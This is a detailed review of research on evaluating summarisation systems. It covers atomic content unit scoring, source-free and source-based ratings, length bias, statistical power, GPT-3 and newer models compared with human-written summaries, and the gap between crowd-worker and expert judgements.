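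CNN and *Daily Mail* articles come with only one set of highlights each, so facts cannot be weighted by how many references contain them. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) therefore adapted the cheaper method by extracting about ten facts from the single reference and counting them equally. Liu and colleagues' protocol derives from this version and lacks the Pyramid's estimate of importance, because a fact counts if one journalist put it in the highlights.

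They named their facts atomic content units, or ACUs, and wrote all of them themselves, which took about 150 hours. For each sentence of a reference, the annotator first writes a unit with the main information, then further units for the other facts, each with just enough context to make sense. From the Harwick reference ("The Mill Street pool in Harwick will close on 30 June because its main tank has cracks"), an annotator might write four:

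- The Mill Street pool will close.
- The Mill Street pool is in Harwick.
- The closure is on 30 June.
- The pool's main tank has cracks.

Crowd workers then mark each unit as present or absent in a system's summary. They see the reference for context but never the article. The score is the share of units present:

ACU score = units present / all units

Since a summary that repeated the whole article would score 1, Liu and colleagues also calculate a normalised score, which penalises summaries longer than the reference:

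normalised score = ACU score × exp(min(0, (1 − s/r) / α))

Here s and r are the word counts of the summary and the reference. The constant α, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, sets the severity of the penalty. Liu and colleagues set α to 2 for these articles because at that value the scores of individual summaries no longer correlated with their length.

Summaries A and B both contain all four Harwick units, so each has an ACU score of 1. The reference has 17 words, A has 31 and B has 26. The length penalty lowers A's score to exp((1 − 31/17)/2), or 0.66, and B's to 0.77, so B scores higher.

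But a different annotator might have added a fifth unit, that the cracks are the reason for the closure. A includes this ("after engineers found cracks"), while B only states the two facts in neighbouring sentences. B's ACU score then falls to 0.8 and its normalised score to 0.61, which puts A ahead.

The false claim about Denby lowers A's score here only because it takes up 12 words. Without them, A would have scored 0.94. Twelve words about the free bus would have lowered the score just as much, even though they would be true and useful to a swimmer.

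Liu and colleagues accept that people may divide a reference differently, but argue that this should not bias comparisons because every system is scored against the same list. Their argument is reasonable for averages over hundreds of articles, where accidents like the fifth Harwick unit should mostly cancel out, but less so for the score of any one summary. They also had several people write units for the same references and found little effect on how well raters agreed in the matching step, but raters can agree equally well on two lists that produce different winners.

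### Ratings with and without the article

To compare the arrangements, Liu and colleagues averaged each system's scores over the 100 articles and calculated the correlation between the 12 averages from one arrangement and the 12 from another. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of averages rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. This table uses the normalised fact-matching scores.

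| | Source-free | Source-based | Reference-based | Fact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-based | 0.926 | | | |
| Reference-based | −0.061 | −0.247 | | |
| Fact matching | 0.048 | −0.093 | 0.762 | |
| Summary length | 0.833 | 0.875 | −0.550 | −0.296 |

The correlation of 0.926 is high, especially since the two groups of raters answered different questions. One group rated how good a summary seemed, and the other rated how well it covered an article. Source-based and reference-based ratings are both supposed to measure coverage, but the correlation between them is slightly negative.

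With only twelve systems, these correlations are uncertain. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.926 runs from about 0.75 to 0.98, so source-free and source-based ratings are clearly correlated. The interval for −0.247 runs from about −0.72 to 0.38, which is too wide to establish a negative correlation. The safest reading is that the table shows no sign of the strong positive correlation that two measures of coverage ought to have.

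Liu and colleagues also calculated the correlations for individual summaries, comparing the 12 summaries of each article and averaging over the articles. Here the correlation between source-free and source-based scores falls to 0.526, but noise in the individual scores could explain a figure this low. If we treat Krippendorff's alpha as the share of a single rating's variation that raters have in common, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 3α/(1 + 2α), which is 0.61 without the article and 0.46 with it. Two measures this noisy would have a correlation of only about √(0.61 × 0.46), or 0.53, even if they measured the same thing, and the observed figure is almost identical. This is a rough calculation, since alpha also reflects differences between articles, and some people rated the same summaries both ways, which would raise the correlation if they carried their rating habits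 from one task to the other. Still, it gives no sign that access to the article added much to the ratings.

What raters are shown also determines which automatic scores look trustworthy. Researchers usually validate these scores by checking whether they rank systems in the same order as human raters do. On a measure of ranking agreement that also runs from −1 to 1, ROUGE-1 reached 0.840 with reference-based ratings and −0.212 with source-based ones. QAEval, which uses questions and answers to compare a summary with the reference, reached −0.076 with reference-based ratings and 0.515 with source-based ones. A researcher could recommend either score and reject the other, depending on what the raters saw. Liu and colleagues advise checking automatic scores that use references against human ratings that also use references. This is consistent, but any fault in the references then affects both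 the scores and the ratings, so it goes unnoticed.

### How much of it is length

The systems' summaries averaged from about 55 to 78 words, and both raters with the article and raters without it favoured the systems with longer summaries. If both groups simply liked long summaries, their scores would agree for that reason alone.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would move together among systems of equal length. If x and y are the two scores and z is length, it is

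r(x, y given z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)]

Liu and colleagues do not report this partial correlation, but it follows from their table. For source-free and source-based scores, it is (0.926 − 0.833 × 0.875) / 0.268, or about 0.74. The scores remain substantially correlated after controlling for length, so raters with and without the article seem to share other preferences too. With only 12 systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.93. Even that is too narrow, because it treats the systems as independent when at least two of them build on a third, BART.

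The same formula gives a less expected result for the other pairs. With length held constant, the correlation between source-based and reference-based ratings rises from −0.247 to about +0.58, and the correlation between source-free and reference-based ratings rises from −0.061 to about +0.86. The apparent conflict between the arrangements is therefore largely a disagreement about length. Raters without a reference liked longer summaries, while raters with one compared summaries with highlights that averaged 55 words, so every extra sentence made a summary less similar. Among systems that write equally long summaries, all three kinds of rating probably favour much the same ones. These estimates are as uncertain as the first (the margin of error around 0.58 just includes zero), but they fit poorly with the idea that source-based raters were responding to something quite unrelated to content.

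A preference for length is not necessarily a bias either. In the scores before the length penalty, systems with longer summaries covered more of the references' facts, with a rank correlation of about 0.82. A rater who scores a fuller summary higher may be answering the source-based question as it was posed. Using the penalised scores means assuming that the reader wants a summary as short as the highlights. Liu and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality, and note that older evaluation campaigns fixed a maximum length in advance.

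### Four raters compared with themselves

Liu and colleagues worried that raters who had the article were still giving the opinion they would have given without it. They call such a preference "input-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on the text being summarized. For example, a rater might like full sentences, or plenty of names and numbers, in any news summary.

They looked for this in the scores of four raters who had annotated around 20 examples. On average, a rater's source-based scores had a correlation of 0.404 with their own source-free scores, but only 0.188 with other raters' source-based scores. Raters' scores without the article were thus a better guide to their scores with it than the scores of others who also had the article.

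Four people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If raters agree with an alpha of 0.22, the expected correlation between one rater and the average of two others is only about 0.28. Most of the gap between 0.404 and 0.188 therefore reflects disagreement among source-based raters, which could come from real differences in taste as well as carelessness. Raters who remembered a summary from the first task might also have repeated their score. The figure of 0.404 suggests that people carry a personal standard from one task to the other, but it doesn't show that the standard is bad.

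A more innocent explanation for the close agreement between the two arrangements is that the systems that write better may also choose better facts. Raters without the article would then notice the writing, raters with it would notice the coverage, and both would favour the same systems.

The design of the source-free task makes this more plausible, because raters scored the different systems' summaries of an article together. Someone who reads a dozen summaries of the Harwick story, most of which mention a free bus to Denby, can work out that the bus is probably real and that the summary with a new pool is probably wrong. They can also see which summaries leave out a fact that most of the others include. So these raters had some evidence about content as well as style, even without seeing the article.

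One way to separate the explanations would be to edit a summary so that it omits the article's main point but reads just as well and is just as long. Raters should then lower their scores if they use the article, but not if they rely on a general impression. Correlations between the scores of ordinary systems can't separate the explanations, because the qualities tend to occur together in those systems.

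### GPT-3 against the fine-tuned models

The 12 systems had all learned from the highlights. To see how a more general model would perform, Liu and colleagues added GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI that wrote its summaries from an instruction, without training on this dataset. They used the text-davinci-002 version, which had learned from human demonstrations and from model outputs that people had rated highly. They also added T0, a model trained on many tasks including summarisation, and compared both with two of the original systems. The ACU scores in this comparison have no length penalty.

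| Summaries | Average words | Source-free | Source-based | Reference-based | ACU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.268 |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.295 |
| References | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | | |

GPT-3's summaries scored highest both with and without the article, but lowest on both measures that use the reference. Raters liked the reference summaries least. Liu and colleagues point out that raters preferred GPT-3 even without seeing the articles, so the preference may have little to do with coverage. A researcher who had only the ratings made with the article would miss this and conclude that GPT-3 covers the articles best.

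Length can't explain GPT-3's lead over BART, since their summaries were equally long on average. It may well explain some of the reference summaries' low ratings, because those were the shortest.

The table also contains some evidence that raters didn't simply carry over the opinions they had formed without the article. If they had, GPT-3's lead over BART should have stayed about the same, but it grew from 0.14 points without the article to 0.24 with it. The references' scores also rose slightly relative to BART's. These shifts are small, and the two questions were worded differently, so they may mean nothing. But their direction is what one would expect if raters had read the article and found that GPT-3's summaries held up.

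GPT-3's low ACU score is also weaker evidence of poor summaries than it seems. The fine-tuned systems had learned from many thousands of highlights what CNN and the *Daily Mail* tend to include, but GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned on them. OpenAI's researchers had found that those highlights sometimes omit key points or add facts that the article doesn't contain. A low score shows that GPT-3's summaries contained different facts from the journalist's, but those facts were not necessarily worse.

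In one of the paper's examples, the article reports that Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty after the Arsenal goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with Oscar. BRIO's summary contained seven of the nine units from the reference, and GPT-3's contained three. GPT-3 wrote that Oscar had to leave the match after a collision with "the opposing goalkeeper", that the referee gave no penalty, and that television pundits thought he should have. It didn't name Ospina, so it got no credit for the unit identifying him as a goalkeeper. It also missed the units on Oscar's nationality and on his leaving at half-time. The pundits' opinion didn't count because the reference doesn't mention it. The list also counts one event twice, with separate units for Ospina "clashing" with Oscar and "clattering" him. Raters who had the article gave GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33.

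Liu and colleagues concede much of this. Besides doubting the references, they write that salience can be inherently subjective, that the original Pyramid used several references and weighted its facts, and that high agreement among raters doesn't make their judgements correct. They argue that the references are still useful for defining a particular task, such as summaries with a maximum length, and for testing automatic scores that measure overlap with a reference. A reference only has to be a fixed target for those purposes, but it would have to be a good summary before it could be used to judge whether GPT-3 or BRIO better informs someone who hasn't read the article.

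The paper shows that, for the 12 fine-tuned systems, source-based ratings of coverage closely track what raters prefer without the source. It also suggests that language models trained on human feedback may overfit to such preferences, but the evidence for this comes from a single model, GPT-3. The researchers did not compare it with an otherwise identical model that had never been trained on human ratings. Raters may have preferred GPT-3's summaries because it had learned their tastes, or because it was a much larger model that wrote better.

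### How many articles a comparison needs

Even a sound rating method can miss a real difference between two systems if it covers too few articles. An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

Liu and colleagues estimated the statistical power of their ACU scores by resampling. They drew many random sets of their annotated articles, allowing repeats within a set, and tested whether two systems differed significantly on each set. The estimated power is the share of sets with a significant difference. They grouped pairs of systems by their difference in the simplest form of ROUGE-1, as a proxy for the true difference in quality.

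For systems 1 to 2 points apart, the power was about 0.20 with 100 articles and 0.50 with 500. About four in five experiments with 100 articles would miss the difference, as would about half of those with 500. The few small experiments that did find it would tend to exaggerate it, because only an unusually large gap in the sample would reach significance.

Liu and colleagues describe samples of 50 to 100 articles as typical, but samples of that size reached 80% power only when the systems were more than 5 points apart. They also reviewed 55 summarisation papers from the main 2022 conferences. Of the 39 that included a human evaluation, none reported a power analysis, and around 93% of the samples had 200 items or fewer. A finding of "no significant difference" in that literature often reflects little more than a small sample.

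Source-free and source-based ratings had higher power than both kinds of reference-based judgement, but that is not a reason to prefer them. Power measures how readily an experiment detects a difference in whatever raters respond to, and a consistent preference for longer summaries is easy to detect. Between the two reference-based methods, fact matching had more power than a single similarity score. Here the higher power is a better argument, and it helps justify the effort of writing ACUs.

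### Later uses and revisions

Several later projects have adopted the ACU scores as a standard. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) used them to train models that write and match the units automatically. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) had earlier automated the Pyramid method, using facts that people wrote in one version and facts that a program extracted in another. *PreSumm* (2025) uses the ACU scores as the gold standard for a model that predicts how well an article will be summarised before any summary exists. The projects that use ACU scores apply the highlights' standard of importance outside the experiment in which Liu and colleagues discussed its limits.

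Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) challenge the units themselves most directly, in *QAPyramid*. They object that nobody has defined an ACU precisely, which Liu and colleagues concede, and that a unit gives no credit for being partly right. For example, a summary that says a vaccine took 30 years to develop gets nothing for the unit "British firm developed the vaccine", though it says that the vaccine was developed. Zhang and colleagues instead break each reference into questions and answers about its verbs, such as who developed something and what they developed. This gives an average of 17 items per reference instead of 11. In 21% of cases, a summary contained some but not all of the items for a verb, which a yes-or-no unit would not have recorded.

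They used the new method to score ten systems on 50 articles from RoSE, Liu and colleagues' dataset. Raters agreed with each other about as well as they had on ACUs, with an alpha of 0.74. The two methods ranked the five systems that both papers scored in nearly the same order, but agreed only moderately on individual summaries. This would be expected if arbitrary choices about units affect average scores less than individual ones.

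The other five systems were language models newer than text-davinci-002, and they did about as well as the fine-tuned ones. GPT-4 scored 0.55 and BRIO 0.56. GPT-3 had come last, and it isn't clear why the newer models did so much better. The models had improved, the items were finer, and Zhang and colleagues say that their instructions also made raters more lenient. Much of the result again depended on length. After penalties for length and repetition, GPT-4 dropped to 0.46 and BRIO only to 0.53, because GPT-4's summaries averaged 103 words and the references 58.

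Zhang and colleagues never showed raters the article, so their work doesn't test whether ratings made with the article follow the preferences raters have without it. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) repeats the concern that language models may have learned raters' prior preferences. It adds that researchers show raters a reference mainly to save them from reading a long source, and that the effect on raters' judgement is poorly understood.

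Researchers still collect ratings without the source when it is too long to show. *Multi-LLM Text Summarization* (2024) gave its seven raters no source for this reason and asked them only about coherence, conciseness and fluency. It dropped relevance because the raters could not have judged it. In Liu and colleagues' source-based arrangement, raters had the article and a question about its key points, but their scores were much like those of people who had neither. Asking about each quality separately may help. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), raters who scored each quality separately gave human-written summaries higher marks for informativeness and faithfulness, but preferred two of the newer models on coherence.

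## Model summaries against human-written ones, 2022 to 2026

Experiments that gave raters access to the source have produced conflicting results on whether language models summarise better than people. Raters preferred the models' summaries in a 2023 experiment, rated the two about equally in one from 2024, and preferred the human summaries by a wide margin in one from June 2026. Models improved a great deal over those years, so the change is more likely to come from differences in the human summaries, the texts, the instructions or the raters.

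### Early wins for the models

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems that Liu and colleagues also tested, text-davinci-002, BRIO and T0, on 100 recent CNN articles and 100 from the BBC. They asked three crowd workers per article to read it carefully, imagine coming across the summaries on social media, and pick the best and the worst. They also asked the workers to penalise factual errors, but otherwise let them decide what makes a summary good.

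By majority vote, raters chose GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones. BRIO came second on CNN with 36%, and T0 came second on the BBC with 30%. All three raters agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, so there was less consensus than these totals suggest. GPT-3's CNN summaries were about nine words longer than BRIO's, but extra length correlated only weakly with extra votes (0.17).

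In this experiment, GPT-3 beat two other models. One of them, BRIO, was at a disadvantage on the BBC articles because it had been trained on a dataset that removes the first sentence of each BBC article and uses it as the reference summary. BRIO wrote obviously bad summaries for about 30% of the new articles, and the researchers replaced these by hand where they could find something better. The experiment included no human-written summaries, yet *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites it among those in which raters tended to prefer model summaries to human-written references.

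In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) compared summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human-written ones on five tasks, each with 50 sources. The sources were single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogues, computer programs, and English news to be summarised in Chinese. Two graduate students per task saw each source with all its summaries and chose the better summary in every pair. All three models beat the human-written summaries on all five tasks. Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary.

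Two raters per task is very few, but the source of the human summaries is a bigger problem. The researchers collected them the same way as in older datasets, so for news articles they used the publisher's own bullet points, which OpenAI's researchers had already found inadequate. One human summary in the paper is just three headlines, starting with "Inside Sprawling Factory Fueling the Arsenal Of Ukraine's Defense". For the Chinese task, the researchers translated the English reference summaries with Google Translate and had a graduate student correct the output.

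### Summaries written for the purpose

A model's summary may beat a reference summary only because the reference is bad. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues avoided this problem in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2024) by paying people to write new summaries.

The researchers used a trial round to choose six freelancers with experience of writing texts such as blog posts. The freelancers summarised 50 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and 50 from the BBC, in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. The model was again text-davinci-002. It exceeded every word limit, so the researchers asked it for 25 words to get summaries of about 50. Mechanical Turk workers scored a sample of the freelancers' summaries the same way they had scored the old references and the model's earlier summaries, judging faithfulness as yes or no, and coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

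| Summaries | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelancers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| GPT-3 | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

When the freelancers' summaries replace the old references, GPT-3's lead on relevance shrinks from 0.95 points to 0.14, and its 0.67-point lead on coherence becomes a 0.13-point deficit. GPT-3's scores are the same in both comparisons, so most of its apparent advantage over people came from the references' low scores. The small remaining gaps mean little, partly because GPT-3's scores come from the earlier round, when its target length was different.

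Six raters judged the same 100 pairs of summaries, each with one by a freelancer (53 words on average) and one by GPT-3 (52 words). Overall, they preferred each about equally often, but they agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). Some raters consistently preferred GPT-3 and others the freelancers, and these preferences cancelled out. Another six raters might well have given either side a modest lead.

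Zhang and colleagues attributed these preferences to style. GPT-3 copied much more from the article than the freelancers did, and its copied passages averaged 12 words, compared with 2 for theirs. One of the six raters, who had also been one of the freelancers, paraphrased heavily when writing but chose GPT-3's summaries 57% of the time.

The raters also judged which summary in each pair contained more facts. Alpha was higher on this narrower question, at 0.32, but the result was still a tie: the raters picked the freelancers' summaries 51.1% of the time.

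### The result from 2026

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared human summaries with those of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources, mostly harder to summarize than single news articles, were Chinese web novels, research papers to be explained to the public, groups of news articles, recorded conference talks, and EU legislation in 24 languages. The human summaries came with the datasets.

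Raters judged the summaries of 1,820 sources, with three raters for each. They saw the source and six summaries in random order, and did not know that a person had written one of them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness (roughly, coverage), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and then ranked all six by overall quality.

The human summaries ranked higher than the models' summaries in 66% to 90% of pairings. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness. They scored 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence, and did not differ significantly from four of the five models on conciseness. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so the preference for longer summaries that raters showed in earlier experiments can't explain why they ranked higher.

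### One verdict or several scores

According to the paper, the results reversed because earlier experiments asked for a single overall preference. A rater weighing everything at once may be swayed by smooth prose and overlook missing content. Scoring each quality separately should prevent this by directing attention to one at a time.

The figures of 66% to 90%, however, come from a single overall ranking. Raters gave overall verdicts in both 2023 and 2026, but reached opposite conclusions. Human-written summaries did not win on separate scores in 2024, when the Mechanical Turk workers rated three qualities and put GPT-3 slightly ahead of the freelancers on two of them. Zhang and colleagues had planned to ask their paired raters about coherence and relevance separately, but dropped the idea after raters in a pilot could not tell these qualities apart from their overall preference.

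A weaker version of the explanation could still be true. The 2026 raters ranked the summaries after scoring them, and someone who has just given a summary 2 out of 5 for informativeness may hesitate to rank it first. This is a guess until researchers test it with a second group of raters who rank the same summaries without scoring them.

Separate scores are still useful for describing a result, because the ranking alone would not have shown that two of the models wrote more coherently than the human writers.

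### Harder texts and better human writers

The evidence for a change in the human summaries is stronger. Zhang and colleagues raised the human score for relevance by 0.81 points by replacing the references alone, and no lead on informativeness or faithfulness in the 2026 experiment was larger than 0.51. The 2026 references included editors' synopses and the EU's official summaries of its own laws, both of which were written as summaries. For the conference talks, the human summary was the research paper's abstract, written by people who knew the work far better than anyone who had only watched the talk.

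The source texts changed as well. In the standard datasets that Goyal and colleagues describe, CNN articles average about 760 words and BBC articles about 430. The 2026 paper divides its research papers into thirds by length. Human-written summaries lead on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third and 0.54 for the longest, and on faithfulness by 0.26 and 0.57. Language models gave these scores, so the results are indirect evidence about human raters. But they fit the idea that models do best on short texts, which earlier experiments mostly used.

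The choice of prompt made less difference. In a test with 120 sources, human summaries won 71% of comparisons on informativeness when the models had the usual detailed prompt, 75% when they had a one-sentence prompt, and 66% when they first had to list the source's main claims.

The researchers also commissioned 24 new human summaries for each dataset. The writers were 81 crowd workers, who had up to 120 minutes per source and were not allowed to use AI. Compared with the original references for the same sources, the new summaries increased the human lead by 0.04 to 0.09 points on informativeness and by 0.03 to 0.08 on faithfulness. These differences are small for 24 sources, though both leads grew in every dataset.

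The new human summaries were meant to address contamination, the possibility that the models had seen the published references during training. The gap between people and models was wider with the new summaries, but this shows only that raters liked them slightly more than the old ones. The researchers conclude that contamination had partly hidden the true gap. That doesn't follow, because if memorised references had helped the models with these sources, they would have helped in both comparisons.

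This result still shows that the human lead did not depend on one particular set of references. But the new writers may have done well because they received the same detailed instructions as the models, which the original writers had not. They also had to meet the same admission criteria as the raters, so they probably shared the raters' idea of a good summary.

### True statements that the source does not contain

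The results may also have reversed because the experiments counted errors differently. Pu and colleagues had annotators mark anything absent from the source as a hallucination, even if it was true. The 2026 guidelines allow full marks for faithfulness if every claim is "supported by the source or verifiable through credible external references", so the 2026 paper's faithfulness score partly measures factuality.

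The rule matters a lot for the human-written summaries of 2023. Pu and colleagues report how many sentences in them contained hallucinations, and what share of the hallucinations were extrinsic (from outside the source).

| Task | GPT-4: errors | GPT-4: extrinsic | Human: errors | Human: extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 8 | 50% | 13 | 62% |
| Groups of articles | 5 | 40% | 62 | 73% |
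| English to Chinese | 16 | 38% | 15 | 33% |
| Dialogues | 5 | 40% | 15 | 53% |
| Programs | 9 | 33% | 46 | 89% |

In total, the human summaries had 151 errors and GPT-4's had 43. Nobody checked whether the extrinsic additions were true. If they were all true and were not counted as errors, the totals would fall to about 44 and 26. GPT-4 would still have fewer errors, but the gap would be much smaller, and on programs the two would be about level. Some of the human errors would count under either rule. For example, one news reference reported a second death "in three months" where the article had "the last several months".

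The 2026 paper argues that judging summaries only against the source is unfair to human writers, because they tend to add true background while models tend to make things up. The test used automatic fact-checkers, which split a summary into single claims and look for evidence for each. When the checkers could use the web as well as the source, the human summaries scored an average of 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models'. When the checkers had only the source, the human summaries still led by about 0.06 on four of the five datasets. They fell behind only on research papers, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 to 0.75 for the models.

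The human summaries of research papers are news articles for the general public, which often explain background that the paper takes for granted. Their score recovered once the checkers could look things up, so most of the additions were probably true. The argument therefore holds for that dataset, but it can't explain the human lead on the other four. On those four, the new rule may have favoured the human writers a little, because raters could accept their true additions while the prompts told the models not to add anything absent from the source.

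Even people who agree on the rule can disagree about what a source supports. The researchers had each of the five models write an abstract of the 2026 paper and listed eight errors in those abstracts. Most are clear, such as Claude Opus 4.6 naming Cohen's kappa as the measure of agreement when the researchers had used Krippendorff's alpha.

One of the eight is doubtful. It concerns a test of what happens when models that judge summaries also judge their own. According to Gemini's abstract, this mainly raises the models' scores for informativeness and faithfulness. The researchers, who had written the source paper, marked that as false and gave coherence and conciseness as the correct answer. But in the paper's table, including the models' judgements of their own summaries reduced the human lead by an average of 0.14 points on faithfulness, 0.08 on coherence, 0.07 on conciseness and 0.06 on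 informativeness. Gemini's sentence was right about faithfulness, where the effect was largest.

### Who the raters were and what they could read

The researchers admitted 167 of 787 candidate raters in 2026. For each dataset, one expert in the field had scored the summaries of 20 sources, and candidates scored the same summaries. To pass, candidates needed a correlation of at least 0.65 with the expert's scores on all four qualities.

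This excludes both careless people and careful people who disagree with the expert. If the expert in EU law valued exhaustive detail, the raters chosen for EU law would tend to value it too. During the main experiment, the researchers sent reminders whenever alpha fell below 0.70 and excluded raters whose correlation with the others fell below 0.60. The final alphas are all 0.70 or higher, far above the 0.07 for overall preference in 2024, but this is partly a result of the procedure.

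Selection of this kind makes raters agree with one another. It would make them favour human summaries only if the experts did, and the paper doesn't report how the experts ranked those summaries. The experts didn't know which summaries were human, which offers some protection. A better check would be how the 620 candidates who failed the qualification test, which included both human and model summaries, rated them. If they also ranked the human summaries first, selection would not explain the preference. The paper doesn't report this comparison, so the effect of selection is unknown.

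It is also unclear how raters dealt with the novels, which may be more than 100,000 Chinese characters long, according to the prompt for that dataset. Reading one that long would take over three hours even at 500 characters a minute. The novel appeared beside the summaries, but the paper gives no reading times and describes no check that raters had read it.

Yet raters agreed most closely on the informativeness of the novel summaries (alpha = 0.84). They may have compared the six summaries with one another, which raters can do without a source. If so, these scores are closer to ratings made without a source than one would expect from the design.

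The fresh summaries raise the same doubt, because their writers had at most two hours. At that reading speed, they could not have finished a novel of 100,000 characters, let alone summarised it. Raters still scored their summaries slightly higher, relative to the models', than the editors' synopses. The 24 novels in that test may have been shorter. If not, the writers must have skimmed, and the raters either did not notice or did not mind.

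Doubts about the novels don't overturn the general result. Novels made up only 300 of the 1,820 sources, and in the test with new summaries, the human-written ones were rated higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness in all five datasets.

The researchers collected the models' summaries between March and May 2026, and developers have since released newer models. Testing whether these have caught up with human writers would require the same sources, human summaries and raters. Otherwise, a different result could be due to the changed conditions rather than the new models.

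## Crowd workers and experts judging against the same source

Different raters can produce different results even with the same sources, summaries and instructions. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) gave crowd workers and experts the same articles and summaries, and found almost no relation between the two groups' scores. Everyone had the article on screen, so access to the source doesn't ensure that raters use it well.

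### One set of articles and two groups of raters

The researchers collected summaries of 100 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from each of 16 systems published between 2017 and 2019. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Coherence meant that the sentences formed an organised whole, and fluency meant that each sentence was well written. Consistency was the researchers' term for faithfulness. Relevance meant that the summary contained the important content and little else.

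The crowd workers came from Mechanical Turk, and each had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more. The experts had all written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis, but they were not experts on the news.

The paper gives both groups' average scores for three summaries of a story about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace.

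| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and correct | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Contains factual errors | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Correct but repeats words | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The second summary claims that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". Experts marked it down heavily for consistency, while the crowd workers' score fell by only 0.4 from the first summary. The third summary says that someone caught the incident on "camera camera camera". Experts treated this mainly as a fluency problem. Crowd workers gave it lower scores for everything, including consistency, though its facts were right.

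Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the gap, but they report that crowd workers generally gave a summary similar scores on all four dimensions. They suspect that an overall impression of each summary influenced all four scores, and a rater can form that impression without opening the article.

Like the raters in OpenAI's experiments, the experts preferred the first three sentences of an article to the published highlights. The first three sentences received higher average scores on all four dimensions, including 4.98 against 4.47 for consistency.

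### Agreement within each group and between them

Crowd workers agreed with one another more than experts did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 versus 0.41), so choosing between the groups on agreement alone would have favored the crowd workers.

The experts then did a second round. If one expert's score was more than 2 points from another's, and the others were within a point of each other, the expert with the outlying score rechecked it. When there was no clear outlier, all three rechecked their scores. They could see and discuss one another's scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this process could have pulled scores towards the average, and say they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

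Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, recalculated agreement for each dimension, presumably from the second-round scores. Expert agreement was 0.798 on consistency, 0.588 on fluency and 0.398 on relevance. This pattern suggests that the second round did more than make the experts conform, since they could have given way to one another just as easily on relevance. An expert who has missed a false claim can go back to the article and find the sentence that contradicts it, but nothing in the article can show whether a detail was worth including.

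Agreement among crowd workers was 0.48 to 0.51 on every dimension. Between experts and crowd workers it was never higher than 0.247, which was the figure for relevance. (Fabbri and colleagues had found a correlation near 0 between the groups' average scores. The two results are hard to reconcile, since averaging should make a shared signal easier to see, but both are low.)

If the two groups had been judging the same thing with different amounts of random error, agreement between them should have been roughly the geometric mean of the agreement within each group. That would be √(0.798 × 0.50), or about 0.63, for consistency and about 0.45 for relevance. The observed figures are far lower, and the shortfall is greatest on consistency, which raters can check against the article. The crowd workers, like OpenAI's raters in 2019, seem to have shared their own standard.

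### Hotel highlights and a view of the Hudson

Perhaps crowd workers would use the source better if checking against it were their only task. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood tried this in *Real-World Summarization* (2025) with hotel highlights, short selling points that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. Workers compared each highlight with the description and marked any words that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check.

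The researchers took more care than most. They ran three pilots, recruited 124 native English speakers with approval rates above 90%, and promised a bonus to anyone who passed two attention checks. These are items with obvious answers that researchers mix in with the real ones to find out who is paying attention. One check paired a hotel in Dubai with a highlight about views "across the Hudson River to New Jersey and Liberty Island".

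Only 24% of the workers passed. The annotation cost almost £800, including the pilots, but when in-house experts reviewed 60 of the marked errors, they found that 32 were not errors. False alarms were more common on longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers marked information as an error when they couldn't find it quickly, although the instructions had encouraged them to search the page with Ctrl+F.

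In *SummEval*, crowd workers gave a false summary nearly the same consistency score as a true one, and they also marked true statements as false. One would expect both mistakes from people who have not found the relevant passage.

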